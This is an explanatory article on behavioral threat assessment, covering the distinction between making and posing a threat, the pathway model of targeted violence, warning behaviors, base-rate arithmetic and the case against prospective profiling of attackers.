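# Behavioral threat assessment and the difference between making a threat and posing one

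## What it means to make a threat and to pose one

Behavioral threat assessment is a method for judging whether a particular person is moving toward a planned attack, and for stepping in before it happens. The US Secret Service developed it in the 1990s to protect presidents and other public figures, and police forces and schools have since adapted it to prevent mass shootings, workplace violence and terrorism. The method's central distinction is between making a threat and posing one. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) state in *Threat Assessment* that some people who make threats turn out to pose them, many who make threats do not, and some people pose a threat without ever making one.

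A person makes a threat by saying or writing that they will do harm, and poses one by being on course to do harm, whether or not they have said so. According to Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*, someone poses a threat when their behavior points to thinking about an attack, planning it or building the capacity for it. Anyone who hears or reads a threat can confirm that it was made, but it is harder to establish that someone poses one, because the attack has not happened and may never happen. Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, accordingly treat "posing a threat" as a professional judgment, which an assessor reaches from all the warning signs in a case. A file stating that someone posed a threat therefore records an assessor's opinion, which can be wrong.

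A person can make a threat without posing one, partly because people threaten for many reasons. Fein and Vossekuil (1998), in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*, list the wish to warn of an attack, to be stopped, to get help or attention, and to express anger or distress. They give the example of a prisoner serving several life sentences for murder who writes to a governor promising to kill the governor by any means necessary. The prisoner is plainly dangerous to some people, but he may want a transfer to another prison or more standing among the other inmates, and he has little chance of reaching the governor from a maximum-security cell.

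None of the three statements includes a number. When they appeared, Fein and Vossekuil were partway through the study of assassins that would supply some. The third statement is true if even one attacker made no threat beforehand. How many attackers threaten first is a separate question from how many people who make threats go on to attack.

### Kinds of threat, and leakage

*Targeted violence* is violence in which an identifiable attacker chooses a particular person, group or place beforehand. The official wording has changed. In 1995, Fein and colleagues wrote of a threat to a particular individual or group, and allowed that the violence might be opportunistic as well as premeditated. The U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024), a guide for state and local police, requires premeditation, includes locations as targets, and generally excludes violence connected to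 other crime, such as a robbery that ends in a killing. The prior choice of a target matters to threat assessment because choosing, planning and preparing take time, and other people may notice. Fein and colleagues called such acts, which include getting a weapon and approaching a target, *attack-related behaviors*.

The usual classification of threats comes from the FBI's *The School Shooter* (O'Toole, 2000), which divides them into four kinds by their wording. A direct threat plainly names a specific act against a specific target, such as "I am going to place a bomb in the school's gym." An indirect threat is vague or tentative, as when someone says that he could kill everyone at the school if he wanted to. A veiled threat hints at violence but leaves the listener to infer the meaning, as when someone tells a classmate that everybody would be better off without him. A conditional threat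 ties the violence to a demand, as in extortion. The same four kinds appear, almost word for word, in the Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team's *Threat Assessment and Threat Management (TATM)* (2023), a joint guide by the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Counterterrorism Center.

O'Toole reported that, in the FBI's experience, more direct and detailed threats were generally more serious. The details had to be plausible; a student who threatens to detonate hundreds of pounds of plutonium in the auditorium is very unlikely to do it. She found no established link between emotional language and danger. These were the impressions of analysts who had worked on threats for years, and she gave no figures to support them. They also apply only to threats that someone has made, so they don't help in assessing a person who has made none.

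Researchers who study attackers use "direct" in a different sense, which depends on who receives the message. Fein and Vossekuil counted a threat as direct if it went to the target or to a law enforcement agency. Meloy and O'Toole describe the case of Maurice Clemmons, who killed four police officers in a Seattle-area coffee shop in 2009. The night before, he told some people to watch television the next day because he was going to shoot some cops. His wording was fairly direct, but he was speaking to third parties, so a researcher who sorts by recipient would record no direct threat.

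Clemmons engaged in *leakage*, which means telling or showing a third party that one intends an attack. O'Toole first used the word much more broadly, for any clue to violent feelings, fantasies or attitudes, including doodles and tattoos. Eleven years later, she and Meloy narrowed it to the communication of an intent to harm a target. They still counted diaries and videos if someone could have discovered them before the attack. The choice of definition affects any percentage that a study reports. A researcher who counts violent doodles will find leakage in more attackers than one who counts only statements of intent, and presumably in more harmless teenagers too.

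### Who built the method

Congress gave the Secret Service full-time responsibility for protecting the president in 1902. The agency commissioned its first behavioral research in the 1960s, and in 1981 it held a conference with behavioral scientists, who recommended that it build its own research staff. Participants in a later conference, on stalking, urged it to examine the most serious assassination cases in depth. It began doing so in 1992 with the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department. Fein and Vossekuil explained that scholars had written a good deal about assassination but little about how attackers choose targets, make plans or communicate beforehand. Over five years, the researchers examined every person they could identify who had attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent figure in the United States since 1949. Fewer than a tenth of these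 83 people had made a direct threat. In 1998 the agency set up its National Threat Assessment Center to continue the research and to train and advise other police forces.

Behavioral analysts at the FBI's National Center for the Analysis of Violent Crime had been assessing threatening messages for some two decades when they began a study of school shootings in May 1998, which eventually covered eighteen attacks and foiled attempts. The killings at Columbine High School in Colorado in April 1999 made the work urgent, and O'Toole's report followed in 2000. Her procedure begins once a student has made a threat, and she warned against using its list of warning signs to predict violence by students who had neither threatened nor acted violently. The Secret Service's procedure begins with any behavior that worries people, so it could flag a student who plans an attack but never makes a threat,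 whereas O'Toole's would not.

The two agencies' approaches have since become more similar. The FBI's *Making Prevention a Reality* (2017), which grew out of a 2015 meeting of experts, uses the Secret Service's three verbs, identifying, assessing and managing, in its subtitle. The FBI's Behavioral Threat Assessment Center also advises police on particular cases. According to Police Chief Magazine's *Applying Counterterrorism Tools to Prevent Acts of Targeted Violence*, the center's staff supported terrorism investigations before extending the work to other targeted violence.

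### Before there is a crime

In ordinary police work, officers establish that a crime occurred, look for the culprit and collect evidence for a trial. Threat assessment starts earlier, from concern about what someone may do, and Fein and colleagues conceded that the authority and tools of the police are "less clear" at that point.

They opened their paper with an example from the *Boston Globe*. In April 1993 a young man at an anti-abortion protest in Brookline, Massachusetts, told the woman leading it that the killer of a Florida abortion doctor was a hero. Alarmed by his manner, she alerted a police officer the same day. In December 1994 a gunman killed two people at abortion clinics in Brookline, and prosecutors charged the man from the protest, John Salvi. Salvi had not threatened anyone in that conversation. Praising a murderer is ordinarily lawful, so an officer looking for an offense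 would not have found one. The example is a little too convenient, though, because other people presumably said similar things that spring and never hurt anyone. An officer who heard them all would have had no easy way to pick out Salvi.

The U.S. Secret Service's guide describes a more everyday case. A family tells the police that a relative has grown increasingly angry at the boss who fired him, blames the boss for his divorce and talks of having nothing left to lose. He has committed no crime, but a threat assessment unit would still take the case. Its members would talk to him and people who know him, check the records they can lawfully access, and look for ways to lower the risk, which might include counseling, help finding work or keeping weapons out of his reach. If evidence of a crime emerged, a criminal investigation would run alongside the assessment. The Secret Service tells units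 to act at the first sign of concerning behavior rather than wait for an explicit threat. Such a low threshold is bound to bring in many people who would never have attacked anyone, and some of what they did will have been protected speech. The Joint Counterterrorism Assessment Team warns officers against acting solely because someone has exercised constitutional rights.

Making a threat, by contrast, is often a crime in itself. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court considered the case of Billy Counterman, who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, including one that told her to die. She stopped walking alone and canceled performances. The Court held that the First Amendment does not protect "true threats", which are serious expressions conveying that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. But prosecutors must show at least recklessness,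 meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would view his words as threatening violence. Colorado had convicted Counterman without showing this, so the Court vacated the judgment. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the speaker planned an attack or could have carried one out.

A person can be guilty of making a threat he never meant to carry out, while someone who has begun to choose a target may not have broken any law. Anti-stalking statutes, which 49 states passed in the early 1990s, cover part of that gap. Congress addressed both making and posing a threat in the Presidential Threat Protection Act of 2000. The act raised the maximum prison term for threatening former presidents, candidates and certain others from three years to five. It also authorized the National Threat Assessment Center, whose founding study had found that most attackers sent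 no direct threat.

Police investigate a threat whether or not it predicts an attack. Fein and Vossekuil point out that a threat usually breaks the law, which is reason enough to open a case. They also had practical reasons for investigating, since some people who make threats may take official silence as permission, and others threaten because they feel they are losing control and want someone to stop them.

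### How a threat can raise the risk when few attackers make one

A threat can be informative even if few attackers make one first. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 people, 1,000 make a threat over some period and 10 carry out a targeted attack. Only one of those 10 had made a threat beforehand. The attack rate is then 1 in 1,000 among people who made a threat and 1 in 11,000 among everyone else.

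| | Attacked | Did not attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Did not threaten | 9 | 98,991 | 99,000 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* of an outcome is how common it is in a group before we know anything else about the members. Here the base rate of attack is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. Threats look like a poor guide to who will attack. Only one of the 10 attackers had made a threat, so police who waited for threats would miss nine attacks. Of the 1,000 people who made threats, one attacked, or 0.1%, so police who treated them all as attackers would be wrong about 999 of them.

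Of the 99,000 people who made no threat, nine attacked, or one in 11,000. A person who made a threat was thus 11 times as likely to attack as one who did not. In this city, few attackers make threats, but a threat still raises the risk. Both are true because threats are rare. Only 1% of the whole population made one, compared with 10% of attackers. The risk stays low after an elevenfold increase because it started so close to zero. O'Toole made the same point about school shootings, writing that when very few people commit an act and a great many show the risk factors, nobody can reliably pick out the few.

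The result depends on how many people make threats, which researchers cannot learn by studying attackers alone. Suppose that 10,000 people in the city had made threats instead of 1,000, with everything else unchanged. One of those 10,000 would then have attacked, and so would nine of the 90,000 others, which is also one in 10,000. Knowing that someone had made a threat would not help predict whether they would attack. Yet a researcher who looked only at the 10 attackers would find in either case that 10% had made threats.

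Police action can also distort the figures. Fein and Vossekuil thought that a prompt response may have kept many threateners from acting. If officers in the original city had followed up on threats and stopped four people from attacking, then without those visits there would have been 14 attackers, five of whom had threatened, and threateners would have been 55 times as likely to attack as other people. A low share of threateners among known attackers may therefore partly reflect how well the police respond to threats.

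The same arithmetic applies to the behavior that threat assessors prefer to watch, such as getting a weapon or showing an unusual interest in a public figure. This behavior is a better sign than a threat only if it distinguishes attackers from everyone else more reliably, and researchers can't know whether it does without counting the people who behaved this way and never attacked.

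## The pathway model of targeted violence

Threat assessors decide which behavior deserves attention by using a theory that a person who attacks a chosen target first goes through a series of steps, some of which other people can notice. The best-known version is Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston's path to intended violence, which dates from 2003. Calhoun was the main designer of the US Marshals Service's process for assessing risks to federal judges, and Weston ran a California unit that investigated threats against state officials. Most of the ideas behind their path had already appeared in the 1995 paper by Fein and colleagues.

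### Principles and evaluation

The 1995 paper sets out four principles:

- Violence is a process as well as an act, and it often comes at the end of a long trail of problems, disputes and failures.
- Violence results from an interaction between a person, the conditions that lead him to see it as a way out, and a setting that permits it or at least does nothing to stop it.
- Attackers consider, plan and prepare before they act, so investigators should look for attack-related behavior.
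- Investigators do better when they bring in other agencies, such as courts, mental health services and employee assistance programs.

When Borum, Fein and colleagues (1999) restated the principles in *Defining an Approach for Evaluating Risk of Targeted Violence*, they dropped the advice about other agencies, which concerns how to run a case. They also added the target to the list of interacting factors, since some targets are easier to reach than others.

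Part of the pathway model is true by definition, since violence counts as targeted only if the attacker chose the target beforehand. Researchers had to study cases to learn how long the process takes and how much of it other people see. Fein and Vossekuil reported that ideas of assassination develop over weeks, months or even years. Threat assessment could not have stopped an attacker who showed no sign of his plans to anyone.

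Fein and colleagues listed five kinds of attack-related behavior: expressing interest in possible targets, communicating with or about them, considering or attempting harm to oneself or others, obtaining or practicing with weapons, and following or approaching a target.

They suggested that investigators evaluate their findings in two stages, first looking for conditions and behavior consistent with an attack, then judging whether the person is moving toward or away from one. Many harmless people would meet the first test. A man who has lost his job, hates his old manager and spends Saturdays at a shooting range would meet it, but he may just be unhappy and enjoy shooting.

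The second stage concerns changes in the person's behavior and circumstances. Fein and colleagues tell the investigator to ask which thresholds the person has crossed, such as violating a court order, making a will, giving away belongings or saying that he is willing to die or go to prison. The investigator also considers what might happen in the person's life, or the target's, to raise or lower the risk. In 1998 Fein and Vossekuil added the question of how fast the person is moving. They advised investigators to write a detailed description of the person's behavior at the start, because without one they could not tell later whether it had changed.

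### The six steps

Calhoun and Weston's pathway starts with a *grievance*. *Broadening campus threat assessment beyond mass shootings* (Hollister and Scalora, 2015) summarizes this step as a sense of injustice, mission, loss or destiny, or a desire for revenge, recognition or fame. Coworkers may hear the same complaint repeatedly, or an office may receive a string of angry letters. A grievance alone means very little, since most people have had one.

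At the next step, *ideation*, the person decides that violence is the answer. Others learn of this only if he talks or writes about it, or shows a new interest in weapons or past attackers.

During *research and planning*, the person works out how to attack. Others may notice him following the target or asking odd questions about the target's routines. During *preparation*, he gets what the plan requires, such as a weapon or transportation. Some people who expect to die in the attack also say goodbye to friends or give away treasured possessions.

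*Breach* means getting past the target's security. A guard or receptionist may see someone who has no reason to be there, but by then there is little time to act. The last step is the *attack*.

Early in the pathway, there is usually more time to intervene but less evidence. Other people learn of a grievance or a violent idea mostly through talk, whereas a purchase or a visit may leave a record that an investigator can check. The people best placed to notice early signs often work outside the police. In *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent* (Police Chief, 2022), Weston and Calhoun recommend training school cafeteria workers, bus drivers and groundskeepers in what to report, because they mix with students all day.

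Weston and Calhoun also acknowledge that most of this behavior is legal and that it does "not prove violent intent." Shooting at a range is an ordinary hobby, but they would view it differently if the shooter held a deep grudge, and very differently if he were firing at a photograph of the person he resented. So an assessor can't tell how far along the path someone is from his behavior alone. Buying a gun belongs to the preparation step only if the buyer means to use it in an attack, and the assessor is still trying to find out whether he does.

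### Eight warning behaviors

The pathway model arranges behavior in a sequence. Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues' *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (2012) instead looks for signs that risk is rising, in whatever order they appear. They proposed eight *warning behaviors*, which they described as acute changes in a person's conduct that call for a response. The definitions below follow Deisinger's *Summary of Proximal & Distal Warning Behaviors* (2021), a training sheet used in Virginia.

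| Warning behavior | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack |
| Fixation | A growing and unhealthy preoccupation with a person or cause, usually while work or social life deteriorates |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or the agent of a cause, or identifying with earlier attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, apparently unrelated to the planned attack, which may serve as a test of one's ability to be violent |
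| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target, even if each act is fairly innocuous |
| Leakage | Telling a third party that one intends to harm a target |
| Last resort | Increasing desperation, in words or deeds, until violence seems the only choice |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target, or telling the police of the threat, beforehand |

The research, planning, preparation and later steps in Calhoun and Weston's model together count as just one of eight warning behaviors, called pathway behavior. A direct threat is another. Meloy and O'Toole called it "arguably the least important" of the eight in attacks on public figures, mass murders and school shootings, where it is also the least frequent. They made an exception for people who know each other well, because direct threats predict violence better in more intimate relationships. It would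 be a serious mistake to dismiss a threat to a former wife because assassins rarely threaten presidents.

Meloy and O'Toole hoped the list would discipline assessors' judgment. An expert who relies on experience alone may call someone dangerous without being able to explain why, and other experts may disagree. With a list, experts at least have to consider the same things and say which they found.

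These definitions still require guessing at intent. Meloy and O'Toole defined a warning behavior as one that precedes an act of targeted violence and is related to it. Nobody can apply that definition before an attack, because nobody yet knows whether there will be one. The 2012 wording avoids this problem by calling the behaviors evidence of increasing risk, but research must then test whether they are. In the newest test, *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) examined 257 people who had made threats and found a fair number of the behaviors also among those who had not been violent.

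### The tenant and the film actor

A case in Fein and Vossekuil's 1998 guide illustrates how an investigator would use the model. A man calls the police about a tenant in his apartment building who seems fixated on a popular film actor. About a month ago, he went to repair her toilet and saw that posters of the actor covered her walls. Yesterday, another tenant told him the woman had said that she and the actor "will both be dead in a week." He has now read in the newspaper that the actor will attend a benefit dinner in the city early next week.

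The woman has not made a direct threat, because she was speaking to a neighbor, and she may not have made a threat at all. She could have been announcing a murder and suicide, expressing a delusion or making a morbid joke. The police have her words at third hand, and Fein and Vossekuil warn that informants sometimes have motives of their own and that eyewitnesses are often wrong. An investigator would want to hear from the neighbor exactly what the woman said and how she said it.

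The guide also bases the investigator's starting presumption on what the person has done. If someone has only shown an unusual interest in a public figure, the investigator presumes that she is harmless and looks for facts that would rebut this. A visit to the target's home or office makes the case more serious. If she has sought or used a weapon in connection with that interest, the investigator presumes that she is a real threat unless the facts show otherwise. So far the police know only about posters and a remark, so the investigator would presume that the tenant is harmless. If the police learned that she bought a gun last week, the investigator would presume that she is a real threat.

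Fein and Vossekuil's questions then lead the investigator to particular facts. Some concern her thinking:

- why she made the remark, and what else she has told friends or written in a diary
- whether she has taken an interest in assassins, stalking cases or weapons
- whether she has delusions about the actor, and has ever acted on them
- whether she has recently suffered a loss, or is suicidal, which is urgent given what she reportedly said

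Others concern her conduct and circumstances:

- whether she has followed the actor, gone to his appearances or tried to get past his security, and whether she has a ticket to the dinner
- whether she is organized enough to plan and carry out an attack
- whether her account of herself matches what she has done
- whether people who know her are worried that she will act
- what might make an attack more or less likely, the dinner being the obvious date to watch

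Interviewing the woman could answer several of these questions, and Fein and Vossekuil prefer to hold such interviews at the subject's home, where an investigator can notice writings, pictures or weapons. But Fein and colleagues warned that if someone has done nothing more than write a celebrity a letter proposing marriage, a visit from an investigator might stimulate an interest that would otherwise have faded. They also feared that an interview could push a desperate, suicidal stalker into acting before the authorities intervened. With the dinner only days away, the investigator might well decide to see the woman anyway, after some quick background checks. The actor's security staff would need to know about her in either case.

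If the investigator learns that she has no ticket and no weapon, has never tried to meet the actor, and was telling her neighbor the plot of his next film, the case will probably close within a day or two. Suppose instead that she bought a ticket and a gun last week and has just given away her cat. The remark that reached the police is the same in both versions, and the investigator can tell them apart only by looking at her conduct. The remark still matters in the second version. People buy tickets to charity dinners and give away cats for all sorts of reasons, and these acts look like preparation largely because of what she said.

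### Statements that count as behavior

Threat assessors' lists of warning signs include both what people say and what they do, although assessors often contrast the two. Two of the five attack-related behaviors in the 1995 paper, expressing interest in a target and communicating with or about one, are largely or wholly communication. A third includes considering harm, which an investigator can usually discover only if the person mentioned it or wrote it down. Among the eight warning behaviors, leakage and direct threats are forms of communication. People can also express desperation in words, and the signs of fixation that Deisinger lists include increasingly strident opinions.

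The preference for behavior over threats therefore applies only to threats made to the target or the police. Fein and Vossekuil gave little weight to the absence of such a threat, but they took great interest in what a person had told family and friends or written in a diary. Two-thirds of the people they studied had said or written something suggesting that they were considering an attack.

It makes some sense to treat threats made to a target differently from remarks made to other people. Someone who threatens a target may only want to frighten him, and can do that without meaning the threat. A remark to a friend is a poor way to frighten a target, who may never hear of it. But people also boast to their friends, joke with them and ask them for help. Meloy and O'Toole noted that leakage is sometimes intentional, so an assessor can't assume that a remark to a third party is unguarded and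 true.

The case of Charles Whitman, who killed 14 people at the University of Texas in 1966, shows how hard it is to interpret such a remark. According to Meloy and O'Toole, he had told a university psychiatrist five months earlier that he fantasized about shooting people from the campus tower. The psychiatrist did not report it, and later explained that other students often made similar references to violence. In hindsight, Whitman's remark was leakage. But if the psychiatrist was right about the other students, the remark alone would not have distinguished Whitman from them, and someone would have had to find out whether he was also making preparations.

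### Steps out of order

Weston and Calhoun describe the steps as ones a person contemplating violence must take to carry it out. But a flyer on the pathway in the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Targeted Violence and Terrorism Prevention* series describes it as "not a checklist and rarely truly linear," and says that people can move back and forth along it or leave it at any point. Fein and Vossekuil had similarly reported that most of the assassins and near-attackers they studied engaged in several of the preparatory activities, but that some did not engage in all of them. ASIS International's *Fast Facts*, a note for security professionals, adds that people can move along the pathway quickly.

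Arthur Bremer, who shot Governor George Wallace of Alabama in 1972, repeated some of the steps on Calhoun and Weston's path. His diary suggests that he first meant to kill President Nixon and went to Ottawa during a presidential visit, but failed to get into position to attack. He then went back to planning, this time targeting Wallace, who was running for president. An investigator who learned that Bremer had given up on Nixon might have wrongly concluded that he was moving away from violence.

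Other people may skip a step or take one early. A hunter who develops a grudge at 50 may have owned rifles since he was 20, so there will be no weapon purchase for anyone to notice. A public place without guards may have hardly any security to breach.

Grievance, the first step on the path, raises a different difficulty. The man who called the police about his tenant did not mention any complaint she had against the actor. She may have wanted a special relationship with him, which Fein and Vossekuil found to be a motive in some approaches to celebrities. Her case fits the path only because the first step is so broad. *Understanding Hunters*, a book chapter on the model, defines a grievance as whatever motive or reason compels the person to act. Every deliberate attacker has a grievance by that definition, so finding one in every case is not evidence for the model.

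The more serious weakness is that researchers derived the sequence from people who had attacked or had come close. Someone who had a grievance, thought about violence, read about his target for a week and then lost interest would rarely appear in their files, so the model provides no estimate of how many people start down the path and stop. Hollister and Scalora noted in 2015 that nobody had measured how common such behavior is among college students generally. Critics had argued that it is common, that it does not predict violence, and that watching for it would bring police attention to harmless students.

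### A guide to inquiry or a forecast

Defenders of the model reply that it was never meant to forecast who will attack. Calhoun and Weston wrote in the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Protecting Judicial Officials* (2006) that an effective threat management process does not imply an ability to predict violence. They described its purpose as finding people who may be a problem, looking into their circumstances and choosing how to manage them. An FBI pamphlet for bystanders likewise states that targeted violence "cannot be predicted" but that some of it can be prevented. Borum, Fein and colleagues doubted that a statistical formula would ever do better at predicting such rare events. They argued that an employer must still act when a worker threatens to kill his supervisor, however rare such killings are.

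This is a good defense of the questions, but it works less well for the decisions that follow. Asking whether the tenant has a ticket or a gun is sensible even if nobody knows how many people with tickets and guns go on to attack, and the answers will often clear someone. But an investigator who closes one case and keeps watching another person is predicting at least that the second person is more likely to attack than the first. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledged this, calling such an investigation "at least in part, an effort to predict specific future violence." They explained that the prediction is conditional, meaning it gives the risk that a particular person will attack a particular target under certain circumstances.

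The path can guide those decisions only if people further along it are more likely to attack than people who have barely started. That is plausible, and researchers can partly test it by comparing attackers with people who worried the authorities but never attacked. But police action distorts this comparison too, because the authorities try hardest to stop those who seem closest to an attack. As Meloy (2012) wrote on Oxford University Press's blog, nobody will ever know which of the people who caused concern would have attacked without intervention.

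## Why threat assessment gave up offender profiling

In *prospective profiling*, a profiler lists characteristics that past assassins shared, such as age, sex, temperament or employment, and treats anyone who matches the list closely enough as a possible attacker. The Secret Service's researchers rejected the practice in the 1990s, largely because the attackers they studied did not match any such list.

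The better-known kind of profiling, which starts from a crime, is called retrospective in *Evaluating Risk for Targeted Violence in Schools* (Reddy, Borum and colleagues, 2001). FBI analysts study the crime scene and suggest what sort of person probably did it, to help detectives shorten a list of suspects. Reddy and colleagues found limited research support for this. They found none, for any type of crime, for prospective profiling, which tries to identify people before they offend. Detectives investigating a murder know there is a murderer to find, so even a rough description may save them time. Almost no school has a future attacker in it, so someone who searches for one doesn't know whether there is anyone to find.

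### The assassins who fit no type

Fein and Vossekuil call the profile of the assassin a myth. The 83 attackers and near-attackers in their study were aged 16 to 73. Almost half had attended college or graduate school. Few had been arrested for violent crimes or weapons crimes, and few had been in a state or federal prison, so a search for people with violent records would have missed most of them.

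They differed from the general population, though. Reason's *Just Your Typical Would-Be Assassin* reports further counts from the full results, published in Fein and Vossekuil (1999), *Assassination in the United States*. Seventy-one of the 83 were male, 63 were white and 41 had never married. Men outnumbered women by about six to one, so being male is associated with a higher risk of attacking a public figure. But knowing this does not help identify attackers, because tens of millions of American men never attacked a public figure.

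A profile can also rule out a real attacker. According to Reddy and colleagues, the most widely accepted profile in 1975 would have predicted that President Ford's attacker would be a slightly built man between 20 and 40 who was born overseas, unemployed, deluded and a loner. Sara Jane Moore, who shot at Ford that year, was a stocky woman in her mid-40s. She was born in the United States, worked full-time as an accountant, had a son and had no history of delusions.

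Mental illness is the trait people most often expect in an assassin. Of the 83 people studied, 46 had seen a mental health professional for an evaluation at some point, but only 16 had received treatment in the year before the attack or approach. Fewer than half of those who chiefly targeted public figures showed symptoms at the time. Fein and Vossekuil concluded that mental illness rarely played a key role. Even the seriously ill attackers usually had a goal, such as drawing attention to a problem, and most remained organized enough to plan. An investigator should therefore ask whether a person could carry out an attack, which can't be determined from a diagnosis.

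This is a claim about causes, so mental illness could still be more common among attackers than among other people. Traits do carry some information. Almost half of the 83 had a history of delusional ideas, surely far above the rate in the general public. *An epidemiological assessment of problematic contacts to members of Congress* likewise found that people who physically approached a member were more likely than the other subjects to have a criminal record and symptoms of major mental illness. However, most people who approach a politician do not attack, and the National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011) treats approachers and attackers separately because findings about them sometimes differ.

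### Three methods that schools were using

After the shootings of the late 1990s, several experts offered schools profiles of school shooters. Reddy and colleagues reviewed two. One, which the FBI published in 1999, was based on six shootings, although other researchers had identified nearly 40 over two decades. Its list of traits included a lack of remorse after the shooting, which nobody can observe beforehand. The other, the "classroom avenger," described all the attackers its creators had studied as white males, although three were not.

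Reddy and colleagues also worried that a profile could bias the judgment of the person using it. An administrator might focus on a student because he wears a black trench coat like those of the Columbine killers, and pay less attention to another who has asked friends where to get a gun. Once she suspects that a student fits the profile, she may look only for facts that confirm her suspicion. Richard Riley, then the secretary of education, also opposed profiling students, and in a 2000 poll 60% of students disapproved of the practice.

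The second method, *guided professional judgment*, has a much better record. An evaluator starts with the base rate of violence among similar people, works through a list of known risk factors, and adjusts the estimate up or down. Reddy and colleagues accepted it as best practice for assessing general aggression, but doubted that it would work for planned school attacks, because nobody had yet established the risk factors for those and the factors for ordinary youth violence might not apply. For example, in studies by the psychologist Dewey Cornell, juveniles evaluated by courts or clinicians after a homicide were less likely to have earlier arrests or trouble adjusting to school than juveniles evaluated after a theft.

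The third, *automated decision making*, leaves the conclusion to a formula or a computer program. Reddy and colleagues acknowledged that formulas often match or beat human judgment where researchers have enough cases to build and test them, but school attacks are too rare for that. Some companies were selling programs that supposedly compared a student with thousands of known cases. There had not been thousands of planned school attacks, so the programs must have used other kinds of cases. Reddy and colleagues also feared that staff would trust the computer over what they knew about the student. They cited an experiment in which experts and novices were well satisfied with a program that gave flawed answers, and only one of them noticed the flaw.

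They recommended the Secret Service's method instead. They called it deductive because evaluators reason from the facts of the case, and called the other three methods inductive because evaluators reason from earlier cases. Four of the six authors worked for the Secret Service, and they judged their own method more leniently than the others. They faulted guided judgment for lacking the necessary research on school attacks and admitted that threat assessment lacked it too, yet still called threat assessment suitable for immediate use. Their case against profiling is strong, but their case for threat assessment over guided judgment is weaker, since an evaluator who works through ten set questions and then reaches a conclusion is using a form of guided judgment.

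### The FBI's grades and its list of traits

A year after the FBI published its profile, O'Toole wrote in the bureau's monograph on school shooters that no such profile exists. She warned that when the media publicize lists of danger signs, they can lead people to label many nonviolent students as potential killers. No research had found traits that reliably separated school shooters from other students.

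Her alternative was to evaluate the threat and then the student who made it. She graded threats in three levels:

| Level | Typical features | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Vague, indirect, inconsistent or implausible | The school interviews the student and parents and decides what to do |
| Medium | More concrete, with some thought about how to act and perhaps a general time or place, but no strong sign of preparation | The school usually contacts the police for more information |
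| High | Direct, specific and plausible, and suggests that the person has already taken steps | The school almost always calls the police immediately |

In one of O'Toole's examples, a student e-mails another "You are a dead man" without giving a motive, time or method. Teachers describe the sender as immature, he has no access to weapons, and the recipient says that he often gets mad and gets over it, so the threat stays at the low level. In another example, a ninth-grader makes a class video in which students appear to shoot others on the school grounds. O'Toole first grades it as medium, then as low once staff learn that the guns were toys and the students have no access to real ones. An anonymous caller who says that a pipe bomb will go off in the gym at noon has made a high-level threat. The school cannot assess a caller it cannot identify, so it must act on the words alone.

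In the first two cases, the grade depended more on facts about the students than on the wording. O'Toole grouped such facts into four areas, which she called prongs: the student's personality, family, school and wider social life. She listed 46 things to look for, 28 of them under personality. They include leakage and practicing with firearms, but also a failed romance, tasteless jokes, a closed circle of friends and strong opinions on subjects the student knows little about. A teacher could probably find several of these in any tenth-grade class.

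O'Toole insisted that this was not a checklist for finding future killers. Assessors were to use it only after a student had made a threat, and to worry only if they found problems on most of the items in all four areas. This answers part of the objection to profiles, because students who threaten are a much smaller group than all students. But she also told assessors that more problems meant more concern, which comes close to scoring students. Education Week (2000) reported a concern that schools might use the recommendations irresponsibly. Reddy and colleagues noted that schools often treated a similar list from the Department of Education as a profile, despite its explicit warning against doing so.

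### Why shared traits do not single anyone out

The main argument against prospective profiles is that school attackers are so rare that even an accurate profile would mostly pick out harmless students. Suppose a state has a million students, two of whom are planning to shoot people at school, and a profile fits both of them and only one in a hundred of the others. That is far more accurate than any real profile is likely to be, but it would still pick out about 10,000 harmless students. Only about one in 5,000 students who fit the profile would be planning an attack.

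Assessing behavior avoids this problem only if harmless people seldom behave the same way. Reddy and colleagues imagine a student who has recently acquired a weapon and told several friends to stay away from the library at nine on Friday morning. They argue that the base rate should not drive the assessment, because if it did, even a student with every known risk factor would be rated a low risk. That may be true when the risk factors are common traits such as a bad temper, but it isn't true of this student. Hardly any harmless student does both of those things, so an evaluator could start from a tiny base rate and still conclude that he was dangerous.

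Traits also change slowly, while the risk of an attack can change within days. Borum, Fein and colleagues cite a popular profile of the violent employee as a white male loner in his mid-30s. A man who fits it today probably fit it last year, so his employer can't use it to judge whether this week is more dangerous than any other. Borum and colleagues also describe how mental health professionals used to regard dangerousness as a fixed quality that a person either had or lacked. By the 1990s most treated risk as a matter of degree that changes with circumstances. For example, if the employee has lost his job and his final appeal is next Tuesday, the employer knows to be most careful around that day.

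Finally, a profile describes a type of person, but an investigator has to decide whether one person poses a threat to one target over one period of time. The murderer who wrote to a governor from prison was dangerous, but an investigator could not learn from any list of his traits whether he had a reason to attack that governor or any means of reaching him.

### What the case method still takes from groups

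Threat assessors still use information about groups. The Secret Service's questions come from its study of 83 attackers and its experience with other cases. Some earlier attackers read about assassins, so an investigator asks whether the person being assessed has done the same. The label "deductive" is therefore misleading, since an investigator can't tell from the facts of a case alone which ones matter.

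It is also easy to mistake a pattern for a profile. The Justice Department announced Fein and Vossekuil's guide in 1998 under the headline *New Report Outlines Shared Traits of Potential Assassins*, but began the text by stating that there was no specific profile. *Reason* magazine quoted the same conclusion, then called Jared Loughner, who shot Representative Gabrielle Giffords in 2011, "pretty typical" because he was male, white, unmarried and unemployed. The Daily Beast's *Inside the Mind of an Assassin* compared Thomas Crooks, who shot at Donald Trump in 2024, with the 83 people in Fein and Vossekuil's study.

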